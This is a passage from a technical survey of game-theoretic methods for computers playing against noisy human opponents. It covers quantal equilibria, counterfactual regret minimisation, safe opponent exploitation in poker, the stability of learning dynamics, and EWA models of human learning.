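Milec and colleagues proved that computing a QNE is PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is among the hardest problems in the class. As λ rises, a quantal response approaches a best response, so a QNE with a large enough λ is an approximate Nash equilibrium. A method that computed a QNE quickly in every case would therefore also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. This argument applies to general-sum games, and zero-sum games may be easier.

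Computing a QSE in a game with several moves is NP-hard, even if the game is zero-sum. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. In the game, the program assigns each number to a group. The person then picks a group without seeing the assignments, and the program receives that group's total. Since the game is zero-sum, the person tends to pick the smaller total, so the program does best when the totals are equal. A side game discourages the program from assigning every number by coin toss, which would make the expected totals equal without solving the problem. Anyone who could compute the QSE quickly could therefore solve the splitting problem quickly.

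Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018) note in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* that finding any Stackelberg equilibrium in a general-sum game with several moves is NP-hard even when the follower is rational. In zero-sum games between rational players, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently, so in those games the person's noise makes the problem hard. Marchesi and colleagues also allow for errors, but they let the probability of error shrink to zero, so their equilibrium poorly describes someone who errs often.

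### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Because exact solutions are out of reach in large games, most researchers adapt counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy would have earned, per round, than the strategies the player actually used. CFR reduces regret at each information set separately:

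1. Both players start by choosing evenly among their actions at every information set.
2. For each action, the algorithm calculates the counterfactual value (the payoff weighted by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead there).
3. It subtracts the value of the player's current strategy there and adds the difference to a running total for the action.
4. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or evenly if no total is positive.
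5. After many rounds, the algorithm returns each player's average strategy.

In a small example, the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Jack. The running totals include a factor of 1/3, the chance of being dealt that card.

| Round | Probability of betting | Payoff of betting | Payoff of passing | Running total for betting | Running total for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −5/4 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
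| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| 3 | 3/8 | | | | |

In round 1, the second player folds to half of all bets, so bluffing seems profitable and the first player bluffs every time in round 2. By then the second player has learned to call with the Queen and King, and every bluff loses 2. Passing would have lost only 1, so the first player cuts the bluffing rate to 3/8 in round 3. The rate keeps changing, but its average settles at a level consistent with an equilibrium.

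Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at each information set. Their bound on this sum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε and both play their average strategies, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

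They applied the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and just under 10^18 game states. They cut this to about 1.65 × 10^12 by treating similar hands as identical. Running the method for two billion rounds took less than 14 days on four processors. In the simplified game, an ideal opponent could then win only 2.2 millibets per hand against the resulting strategy, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet size. A player who always folds loses 750 per hand. How much an ideal opponent could win against the strategy in the full game was too hard to calculate.

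Milec and colleagues changed the algorithm so that only the program minimises regret, while the simulated person gives a quantal response in every round. They called this version CFR-QR. In more than 20,000 test games, it produced a strategy within a millionth of a best response to the person's play, so it had found a QNE. They conjecture that it always does. They proved that in one-move zero-sum games it reaches a QSE if the person's errors depend only on how the actions rank, for instance if the person takes the best action half the time and the second-best 30% of the time. Logit errors also depend on the size of the payoff differences, so the proof does not cover them.

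### Balancing winnings against safety

A program that departs from equilibrium to exploit a person's errors becomes exploitable itself. Milec and colleagues define a strategy's gain as the amount it wins from the noisy opponent above the value of the game. In the example with columns A to D, the QSE commitment gains 0.0076 more than equal mixing. But a rational opponent would always respond with B and hold the program to −4.885, 0.385 below the value. The commitment is therefore worth making only if the chance of facing a rational opponent is below about 2%.

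Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a method for choosing how much to risk on a model of an opponent. They imagine a program with a model, built from the opponent's past play, that is expected to hold in, say, 75% of hands. The program solves a modified game that begins with a hidden chance move. With probability p, this move forces the opponent to follow the model. Otherwise the opponent plays freely. The program's equilibrium strategy in the modified game, called a restricted Nash response, is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1. For any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model.

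In Kuhn poker, the best response to the timid second player, who never bluffs with the Jack or calls with the Queen, wins 1/6 per hand but loses 1/2 if that player has adapted. The restricted response is an equilibrium strategy when p is below 2/3 and the full best response when p is above 2/3. At p = 2/3, the best response averages −1/18, the same as an equilibrium strategy. In larger games the change is more gradual, and a program can often greatly reduce its risk by giving up a little of its winnings.

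Johanson and colleagues tested the method in limit hold'em. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed best responses and restricted responses to them. They chose p to keep exploitability near 100 millibets per hand. The table shows results in millibets per hand for strategies aimed at A60, a weak program, and for a near-equilibrium strategy.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
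|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |

The best response lost heavily to every program except the one it was designed to beat. The restricted response won about a quarter as much as the best response against A60 and roughly broke even against the other programs, where the near-equilibrium strategy did better. In another test, an adaptive player chose among four ready-made responses based on their results so far. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar programs, it did better than the near-equilibrium strategy when choosing among restricted responses, but did poorly when choosing among best responses.

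The same idea works when the opponent responds to the program instead of following a fixed model. In the restricted quantal response (RQR) of Milec and colleagues, the simulated opponent gives a quantal response with probability p and a best response otherwise, and the algorithm adjusts p to raise the program's winnings. A simpler method, COMB, mixes a Nash strategy with a QNE strategy in the proportion that wins most. In randomly generated zero-sum games, both methods gained more than either the QNE or the best Nash strategy, and RQR was the least exploitable of the methods that model the opponent. The largest gains came from searching directly for the QSE by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff, but this was too slow for even moderately large games.

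The largest test was Goofspiel 7, a bidding card game with almost 100 million possible histories. Each algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Gain against the noisy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CFR | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| CFR-QR | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| RQR | 2.412 | 3.849 |

RQR doubled the winnings of ordinary CFR but was more than 30 times as exploitable. On these figures, ordinary CFR is the better choice if the opponent has more than about a 25% chance of being perfectly rational. Few people could find the best response in a game of this size, so the worst case probably overstates the danger from a human opponent. The gain may also be overstated, because the program computed its strategy against exactly the error rule that the simulated opponent followed.

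Ganzfried and Sandholm took a stricter approach, called safe exploitation. As Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) explain in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, a program tracks its profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that amount. Its expected total over the match therefore never falls below what equilibrium play would guarantee.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player uses the equilibrium strategy that always bets the King. A second player who calls these bets with the Jack loses 2 instead of 1 in one deal out of six, and so gives away 1/6 per hand on average. The best response to the timid player risks 4/9 per hand, so the program would need to collect these gifts for nearly three hands before it could play that response once. But the timid player gives nothing away against equilibrium play, so a program that follows this rule would never exploit that player.

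### Exploitation in large games

In a large game, a program searches only a few moves ahead and estimates the rest. According to the 2025 paper by Milec and colleagues, earlier methods assumed that the opponent would play rationally beyond the search limit, and so missed any later mistakes. Their example is a game of Battleships on a 2×2 board with one single-square ship, against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left corner last. Putting the ship in that corner wins every time. An earlier method scored 0.25, the value of the game, when it searched one or two of the opponent's moves ahead. It found the winning placement only when it searched three ahead.

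The newer method also uses its model of the opponent beyond the search limit, by sampling how the rest of the game would go. It won every game at every search depth. It also found the right corner on a 5×5 board with two ships, a game with more than 10^50 possible histories. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with two betting rounds, it won 2.3 per hand against an opponent who was passive in the first round and aggressive in the second, while the earlier method won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents the difference was small, 2.54 compared with 2.48. In all these tests the researchers gave the program the model of its opponent, so they did not test how well it could learn one.

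Other researchers train neural networks to recognise an opponent's weaknesses during play. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends an existing poker program with a component that analyses earlier hands, and trains it against a varied group of weak opponents. The program learned to exploit weak players, including types that were not in its training, and did no worse against equilibrium opponents. *StratFormer* (2026) also uses a learned model to adapt to its opponent in Leduc hold'em.

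In large games, a program's fallback strategy is itself only an approximate equilibrium, so the program cannot be guaranteed to earn at least the game's value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) therefore sets a weaker standard, requiring that a program that adapts do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it started with. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, also start from the fact that strategies not designed to exploit anyone may still be exploitable. They aim to protect the program both from accidental errors in its model of the opponent and from opponents who deliberately mislead it.

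### When the model is wrong or the person changes

In the example with columns A to D, a small error in estimating λ is enough to make the QSE commitment a mistake. The table shows the program's payoff when it assumes a λ of 0.92 but the person's true λ is different.

| True λ | Equal mixing | 0.885 on X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.257 | −4.242 |
| 0.92 | −4.484 | −4.476 |
| 1 | −4.490 | −4.507 |
| 1.2 | −4.497 | −4.574 |
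| 2 | −4.500 | −4.730 |
| Infinite | −4.500 | −4.885 |

If the true λ is 1, the commitment already gives the program a lower payoff than equal mixing, and less than the value of the game. The program loses nothing if the person is noisier than expected, at least at a λ of 0.5. The danger is overestimating the person's errors, which could easily happen if the person improves with practice. The gain from commitment is unusually small in this game, so other games may leave more room for error.

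In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an opponent changes style partway through a match. Their program, SafeAdapt, starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and can depart from it only by a fixed total amount over the session. When recent play stops resembling earlier play, the program returns to its starting strategy. The table gives results in Leduc hold'em, relative to that starting strategy. Recovery is the number of hands the program takes after a change to get steadily ahead of the starting strategy again.

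| Method | Result against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +0.110 | −0.185 | 45 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 28 |
| StratFormer | +0.066 | −0.045 | 18 |
| SafeAdapt | +0.072 | −0.013 | 9 |

The best response won the most from weak opponents but lost even more to its worst opponent, and took five times as long as SafeAdapt to recover. These opponents were simulated, but Hu and colleagues also used records of human poker. Taking a player's earlier actions into account made predictions of the next action about 7 percentage points more accurate for players outside the training data. They did not test how much a program with predictions this accurate could win from people.

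*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents a program that limits its losses even when its model of the opponent is wrong. The program records how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations and treats a habit as real only when the evidence clearly separates it from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response to a cautious estimate of the habit. Before using this response, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount is more than 0.15 chips per hand. This calculation does not depend on the model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss above the limit.

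Over 800 hands of Leduc hold'em against each of 24 scripted opponents, the program won an average of 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play. A best response with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have won 1.169. A rival method used the same model but played the full best response half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It won 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 per hand from it.

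Li and Huang also tested opponents that adapt. One played as if it had a weakness, then switched to the best response once the program began to exploit it. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while a version without the limit lost 1.25. Against an opponent that recomputed its best response every time the program changed strategy, the version without the limit lost 1.79 chips per hand, while the version with the limit never had an expected loss above about 0.06 on any hand. To calculate the worst case, the program has to go through the entire game tree, which is possible in Leduc hold'em but not in full-size poker.

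The program must wait a long time for evidence when the opponent's errors are small and spread over many decisions. To confirm that someone takes an action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium 10%, it needs about 1,000 observations of that type of situation, but it gathers only a few dozen in 800 hands. It began to exploit one of twelve such opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

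## Whether two adapting players settle, and where

An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the players reach it and return to it after a disturbance. The definitions of Nash, quantal and Stackelberg equilibrium do not guarantee either. When both sides adapt during play, the outcome also depends on how each learns and how fast.

A stationary point of a learning process is a pair of strategies that neither player's learning rule changes. The point is locally stable if play that starts close to it moves towards it. A pencil balanced on its tip, for example, is at a stationary point that is not stable.

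Convergence can mean that the strategies the players use each round approach a fixed pair (convergence of actual play) or that the averages of those strategies over all rounds do (convergence of average play). Average play can converge while the strategies themselves keep changing.

### Circling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, Row wins 1 from Column if two coins show the same side, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows Heads half the time. Suppose the players instead take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last move. If Row shows Heads, Column switches to Tails, Row follows, Column switches back to Heads, Row follows again, and so on forever. Each player still shows Heads half the time on average, as in the equilibrium, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every move.

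Smoother learning also goes in circles. Let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column show Heads. Row's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Column's is the same number with the opposite sign. If each player keeps shifting probability in the direction that raises their own payoff, at a speed proportional to the gain, then:

rate of change of p = 4(q − ½)

rate of change of q = −4(p − ½)

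These equations describe a circle around the equilibrium.

| Stage | Row's probability of Heads | Column's probability of Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Quarter circle | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Half circle | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Three-quarter circle | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average over the circle | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start, an opponent who always showed Tails would win 0.4 per round from Row, even though Row's average strategy is unbeatable. The guarantee for counterfactual regret minimisation also covers only the average strategy. That is enough for developers who freeze the average strategy after training, but a person who plays against a program that is still learning faces its current strategy.

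If the players adjust in steps, each step also moves them slightly further from equilibrium. When a step changes the probabilities by a tenth of the rates above, their distance from it grows by about 8% per step until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

In fictitious play, another learning rule, each player best-responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the last one. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) note that fictitious play converges to the equilibrium in games like matching pennies, while replying to the last move does not. They attribute the failure to players adapting to each other too quickly. They also predict that cycling will be detectable, because players' recent moves will help predict their next ones.

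### Stability in a quadratic game

Many interactions involve a continuous quantity, such as how hard to steer, instead of a choice between two actions. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, analyses games in which a person chooses a number h, a machine chooses a number m, and each tries to reduce a cost. The simplest version has quadratic costs. With both actions measured from the stationary point, the parts of the costs that affect learning are:

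person's cost = ½·a_H·h² + b_H·h·m

machine's cost = ½·a_M·m² + b_M·h·m

The a terms measure how sharply a player's cost curves with their own action, and the b terms measure how the other player's action changes the best choice. Each player moves in the direction that lowers their own cost, and the machine adapts r times as fast as the person:

rate of change of h = −(a_H·h + b_H·m)

rate of change of m = −r(a_M·m + b_M·h)

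The Jacobian is the table of coefficients in these equations.

| | Effect of h | Effect of m |
|---|---|---|
| Person's rate of change | −a_H | −b_H |
| Machine's rate of change | −r·b_M | −r·a_M |

A system like this returns to its stationary point exactly when the sum of the diagonal entries (the trace) is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace is −(a_H + r·a_M) and the determinant is r(a_H·a_M − b_H·b_M). If each player's cost is convex in that player's own action, a_H and a_M are positive and the stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. The trace is then negative, so the equilibrium is stable if and only if a_H·a_M is greater than b_H·b_M.

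To see why, suppose the machine moves by one unit. The person's best response is to move by −b_H/a_H, and the machine's best response to that is to move by b_H·b_M/(a_H·a_M). The condition requires this second machine move to be less than one unit. If both a terms are 1 and both b terms are 2, a disturbance of 0.1 grows to 0.4 after one round of responses, and the players leave the equilibrium even though neither could gain by deviating from it alone.

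The condition always holds if the b terms have opposite signs, as they do in zero-sum games, but large steps can still prevent convergence. With a terms of 1 and b terms of 2 and −2, play spirals toward the equilibrium if players move by less than 0.4 times their gradient at each step, and away from it if they move by more. Matching pennies is a borderline case. Each player's payoff is linear in their own probability, so both a terms, and therefore the trace, are zero, and continuous play neither approaches the equilibrium nor moves away.

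### When relative speed matters

The ratio r does not appear in the stability condition. If both costs are convex and each action is a single number, a stable equilibrium stays stable however fast one player adapts relative to the other.

Relative speed does matter if one player's cost curves downward. In one of Chasnov's examples, a_H is −0.4, a_M is 1, b_H is 1 and b_M is −1. The stationary point is the person's worst nearby action, because moving in either direction would lower their cost if the machine stood still. The determinant is positive and the trace is 0.4 − r, so the point is stable if the machine adapts more than 0.4 times as fast as the person. When the person drifts away, the machine follows, and the person can then lower their cost by going back. Settled behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium.

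When actions have several dimensions, one player can make a stable Nash equilibrium unstable by learning more slowly. Zero-sum games are an exception if each player's cost function is strictly convex in their own action. Learning rates also affect which of several equilibria the players reach. Chasnov simulated four particles that had to cross a circle without colliding, and changing individual learning rates led to different sets of paths. In a zero-sum example where play mostly rotated around the equilibrium, the players converged fastest when one learned 28 times as fast as the other.

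### A fast machine makes the person the leader

Chasnov's main example uses these costs:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15 and the machine's is m = h, so the Nash equilibrium is at h = m = −0.2. It is stable because a_H·a_M, which is 1, is greater than b_H·b_M, which is 1/3.

At each update, the machine moves a fraction α of the way from its current action to h. If α is 0 and the machine stays at −0.2, the person does best by choosing −0.2 as well. If α is 1, the machine matches the person immediately. Whatever the person tries, m equals h by the time they see the result, and their cost becomes:

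0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

The person's cost along the machine's best-response curve is lowest at h = 0.2. By minimising it, the person is now acting as a Stackelberg leader. They only need to try different actions and keep those that lower their cost, without knowing the machine's cost, seeing its action or intending to lead. The person's cost falls from 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.080, while the machine's stays at 0.020.

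Chasnov points out that if the person also followed their own gradient, treating the machine's action as fixed, the Nash equilibrium would remain the stationary point whatever the difference in their speeds. The outcome moves away from that equilibrium because the person judges each action by the resulting cost, which includes the effect of the machine's reaction.

The calculation extends to intermediate speeds. Suppose the machine completes a share s of its adjustment during each of the person's trials. The person then has no reason to change when h = (22s − 10)/(50 + 10s), and in the long run m equals h.

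| Share of adjustment completed | Resting point | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.113 | 0.004 |
| 5/11 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

In this game the person benefits from every increase in the machine's speed, while the machine does best at an intermediate speed. A machine that only reacts can therefore give the person the advantage by reacting too fast. Chasnov tested the shift from a Nash to a Stackelberg equilibrium on people, as did *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

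### Anticipating the other side's reactions

A more sophisticated machine could predict how the person will react. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each player has a conjecture about how the other's action changes in response to their own. Each player's action is best given their conjecture, and each conjecture matches how the other player reacts.

In Chasnov's example, the machine follows a rule m = L·h, where L is the slope of its response. To estimate the person's reaction, it adds a small constant to the rule and compares the change in h with the change in m. For a person who best-responds, this ratio is R = (7L − 5)/(5L − 15). The machine's best slope, given R, is (1 − 2R)/(1 − R). Repeating the two calculations gives:

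| Round | Machine's conjecture R | Machine's slope L | h | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 1.17 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 2 | −0.35 | 1.26 | 0.262 | 0.329 |
| Limit | −0.54 | 1.35 | 0.276 | 0.373 |

Near the limit, each round roughly halves the remaining distance. The machine's more accurate model of the person raises the machine's cost from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine accounts for the person's reaction to its action, but not to its choice of rule. The person takes advantage of each new rule, and their cost falls to 0.060.

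In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower, instead of a single action, and picks the rule that leads the follower to the outcome the leader prefers. Here the machine is the leader, and its cost is lowest at h = m = 0. Near that point, a small increase in h raises the person's cost by 2/15 per unit, and a small increase in m lowers it by 22/75 per unit. If the machine raises m by 5/11 for each unit increase in h, the two effects cancel and the person has no reason to leave h = 0. A machine that completes 5/11 of its adjustment during each trial steers the person to this point for the same reason.

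The machine can find this slope without knowing the person's cost or estimating their reactions. It tries two slightly different slopes, compares its own cost under each, and moves towards the one with the lower cost. Chasnov proved that this process converges to 5/11 if it starts close enough and takes small steps.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
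| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leads | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person does worse under the machine's rule than they would as the leader, but better than at the Nash equilibrium. That ranking depends on the chosen costs, and in another game the same method could leave the person worse off than at the Nash equilibrium.

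### Cycles and chaos in complicated games

The quadratic game settles partly because each player's cost varies smoothly and has a single minimum. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied games without this structure, giving each of two players 50 actions and drawing the payoffs at random. The players learned by a version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a model of human learning that combines the payoffs a player received with those other actions would have earned.

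In some simulations the strategies settled, while in others they entered a limit cycle, repeating the same sequence forever, or became chaotic. Chaotic strategies never repeated, and tiny differences in the starting point grew over time. In the most complex cases, an action could stay extremely unlikely for a long time, with a probability as low as 10^−72, and then suddenly become one of the most likely.

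Play was usually stable when the game was close to zero-sum and the players quickly forgot past results, and usually unstable when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. A careful observer might learn to predict a simple cycle, but no realistic amount of past play would let them predict the most complex chaos. Galla and Farmer therefore conjecture that no learning rule can master some games. They also found that learning parameters fitted to real people were near or inside the chaotic range, although most of those experiments used much smaller games.

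Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a simple way to predict when learning will fail. They traced the best replies through each game, as in the first matching pennies example. The sequence ends either at a fixed point, which is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, or in a cycle. Their measure is the number of actions per player that belong to cycles, divided by the sum of that number and the number of fixed points. A game scores 2/3 if it has one fixed point and one cycle in which each player uses two actions.

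They then generated 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and ran six learning rules, including fictitious play, EWA and a form of level-k learning, from 100 starting points in each game. For every rule, the measure explained more than 75% of the variation in how often learning failed to converge, after averaging over games with the same pattern of cycles and fixed points. The measure is less reliable for a single game. Learning failed to converge in some games without cycles, and it settled on a mixed equilibrium in some games with only cycles.

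Cycles are very common in large random games. With 10 actions per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games had no cycle. With 30 actions and uncorrelated payoffs, 16% had no cycle, 48% had both cycles and fixed points, and 36% had only cycles.

The two studies seem to conflict on competition, which made play more stable in the first and cycles more common in the second. The results probably differ because competitive games often have only mixed equilibria. Players who always choose a best reply can never settle at a mixed equilibrium, but forgetful learners who respond weakly to payoffs can.

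These percentages describe random games, and real games are not random. In a price war, for instance, neighbouring prices earn similar profits, while in a random game the payoffs of neighbouring actions are unrelated. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games may be unusual, but argue that this would then need explaining.

### How noise restores convergence

Players who cannot see each other's choices often have to randomise, and a player who randomises at equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions they mix. In Kuhn poker, for example, bluffing and passing with the Jack earn the first player the same amount at equilibrium. Changing the bluffing rate doesn't affect the player's expected winnings until the opponent adapts, so the player has no immediate incentive to return to the equilibrium rate. This is the same zero curvature that makes the players' strategies circle in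 matching pennies, and it helps explain why learning so often cycles in games with imperfect information.

Regularisation adds the missing curvature by rewarding randomness. Each player maximises their expected payoff plus T times the entropy of their strategy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The maximising strategy is the logit response with λ = 1/T. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* defines a QRE as a Nash equilibrium of the game with this extra term. The logit response can therefore describe both human error and randomness deliberately built into an algorithm.

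In matching pennies, the entropy term makes both a_H and a_M equal to 4T at the equilibrium, so the trace becomes negative and play spirals inwards. With T at 0.1, a small disturbance shrinks to about 53% of its previous size with each loop, and with T at 0.25 it shrinks to about 21%.

In this game, noise in one player is enough for play to settle. If the person is noisy and the machine is not, the trace is −4T, which is still negative, and play settles at a quantal Nash equilibrium. The person's errors can stabilise an interaction that would circle forever between two error-free learners.

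Regularisation also moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium, as in the lopsided version of matching pennies. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) bounds the error by showing that, at a QRE, no player can gain more than T × ln(number of actions) by switching strategy. With T at 0.1 and ten actions, the bound is 0.23. *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* (Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) studies how close a QRE is to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Developers can reduce the error by lowering T as training proceeds, but a smaller T slows convergence.

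The strongest guarantees are for zero-sum games, including networks in which each player plays several two-player games at once. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-exploitation In Multi-agent Competition*, proved that a common learning rule, smooth Q-learning, always converges to the unique quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in such networks if every player keeps exploring, even at different rates. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) covers games with several stages. Its method works backwards from the last stage, finds the unique QRE at each stage, and uses these to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

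Learners can reach a QRE even when they do not see all of each other's actions. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) presents a method in which each player forms beliefs about the opponents whose actions it can see and relies on its own payoffs for the rest. The method converges in zero-sum networks and in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change. It converges faster when players see more of their opponents' actions.

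In other general-sum games, a little noise may not be enough to guarantee a single QRE. In the earlier example of two firms choosing communication equipment, where the high-bandwidth kind pays off only if both buy it, there are three QREs when λ is 4. In one of them each firm buys high-bandwidth equipment 98% of the time, and in another each does so 2% of the time. The game has a single QRE only when λ is 2 or less. That much noise prevents the firms from coordinating, so each chooses at random and earns 1 on average, half of what it would earn if both reliably bought high-bandwidth equipment.

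*Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Shukla, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) replaces entropy with a broader class of penalties. Each player maximises λ times the expected payoff minus a convex penalty on their strategy. Some penalties let a player drop a bad action entirely, which the logit rule never allows. A generalised QRE always exists, and it is unique if the penalties curve strongly enough to outweigh the players' influence on each other.

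Zhao, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decentralized Learning of Generalized Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how players can learn such an equilibrium without a central coordinator. A simulator repeatedly plays the game with the players' current strategies, and each player adjusts their strategy using noisy estimates based on the results. The estimates are least reliable for actions the simulator seldom tries. In the 2025 version, Shukla and colleagues tested a related algorithm on games with up to 1,000 actions, where it needed fewer rounds than existing methods.

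The convergence analysis assumes a unique equilibrium and covers games in which all players choose once, at the same time, not games with a sequence of hidden cards and bets. It also assumes that every player follows the algorithm. Developers can arrange this when they train programs against each other, but they can't make a person follow the algorithm or replay thousands of rounds between updates.

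## Simulations of learning machines against model humans

The convergence results above apply when both players follow a known learning rule. Researchers have also simulated machines that use their partner's learning rule to plan their actions, and partners that weigh gains and losses as psychologists believe people do. All these studies used a program in place of the person. Such simulations can show how a particular way of learning can lead to an outcome. But the model human keeps following the researchers' rule however badly things go, so the simulations cannot show how real people would react.

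### Experience-weighted attraction

EWA gives each action a score, its attraction, and updates the scores after every round. It also keeps a measure of experience, N, which determines how much a new payoff counts against the old scores:

N = (1 − α)(1 − κ) × previous N + 1

attraction = [(1 − α) × previous N × previous attraction + weight × payoff] / N

The payoff is what the action earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's latest move. The weight is 1 for the action the player took and δ for every other action. The player then chooses by the logit rule, using attractions in place of expected payoffs, with a noise parameter τ equal to 1/λ.

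| Parameter | What it controls | Near 0 | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Forgetting | All past rounds count | At 1, only the last round counts |
| κ | How payoffs build up | Attractions are averages | At 1, attractions are running totals |
| δ | Payoffs of actions not taken | The player ignores them | At 1, they count as much as real payoffs |
| τ | Noise | The highest attraction almost always wins | Choice is nearly random |

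Fictitious play and reinforcement learning, two older models of learning, are special cases. If δ is 1 and κ is 0, each action's attraction is the average payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past moves, and with no noise the model is fictitious play. The average weights all past moves equally if α is 0 and favours recent ones if α is higher. If δ is 0, the player learns only from payoffs it received, which is reinforcement learning.

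*Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) proposed the model and fitted it to three sets of experimental data. The estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give payoffs they had missed about half the weight of payoffs they received. The share of the old attraction that carried over to the next round was usually between 0.8 and 1.

Experience settles within a few rounds, as Pangallo and colleagues point out, and the update then becomes much simpler:

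attraction = (1 − α) × previous attraction + [1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)] × weight × payoff

For example, if α is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, the player keeps 90% of the old attraction and adds 55% of the weighted payoff. When two EWA players face each other, their play may cycle or become chaotic. In the next simulations, only one player learns this way, and the other player knows this.

### Planning against the learner

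Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, worked out how a machine can plan against a partner that uses Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. Two of the three researchers then replaced the Q-learner with an EWA learner as a model of a person. Their machine knows the payoffs and the person's learning rule, and works as follows:

1. It watches both players' moves and uses the update equations to calculate the person's current attractions.
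2. It treats the attractions as the state of a control problem. They determine how likely the person is to take each action, and each move the machine makes changes them.
3. Because attractions can take infinitely many values, it divides their range into 100 intervals.
4. It uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from later payoffs to earlier choices, to find its best action in every state. A payoff one round later counts 80% as much.
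5. It plays the planned action, updates the attractions and repeats.

The researchers set α at 0.1, κ at 0.5, δ at 0.5 and τ at 0.01, without fitting these values to anyone's behaviour. The value of τ matters most because it makes the model human almost perfectly predictable.

Their zero-sum game shows why. An attacker (the machine) sends either deceptive emails or malware, and a defender (the model human) protects against one of them. The defender wins 1 from the attacker by protecting against the attack that was sent and loses 1 otherwise, as in matching pennies. The table shows the attractions calculated with the simplified equation, assuming the defender happens to protect against email first and the machine attacks with malware.

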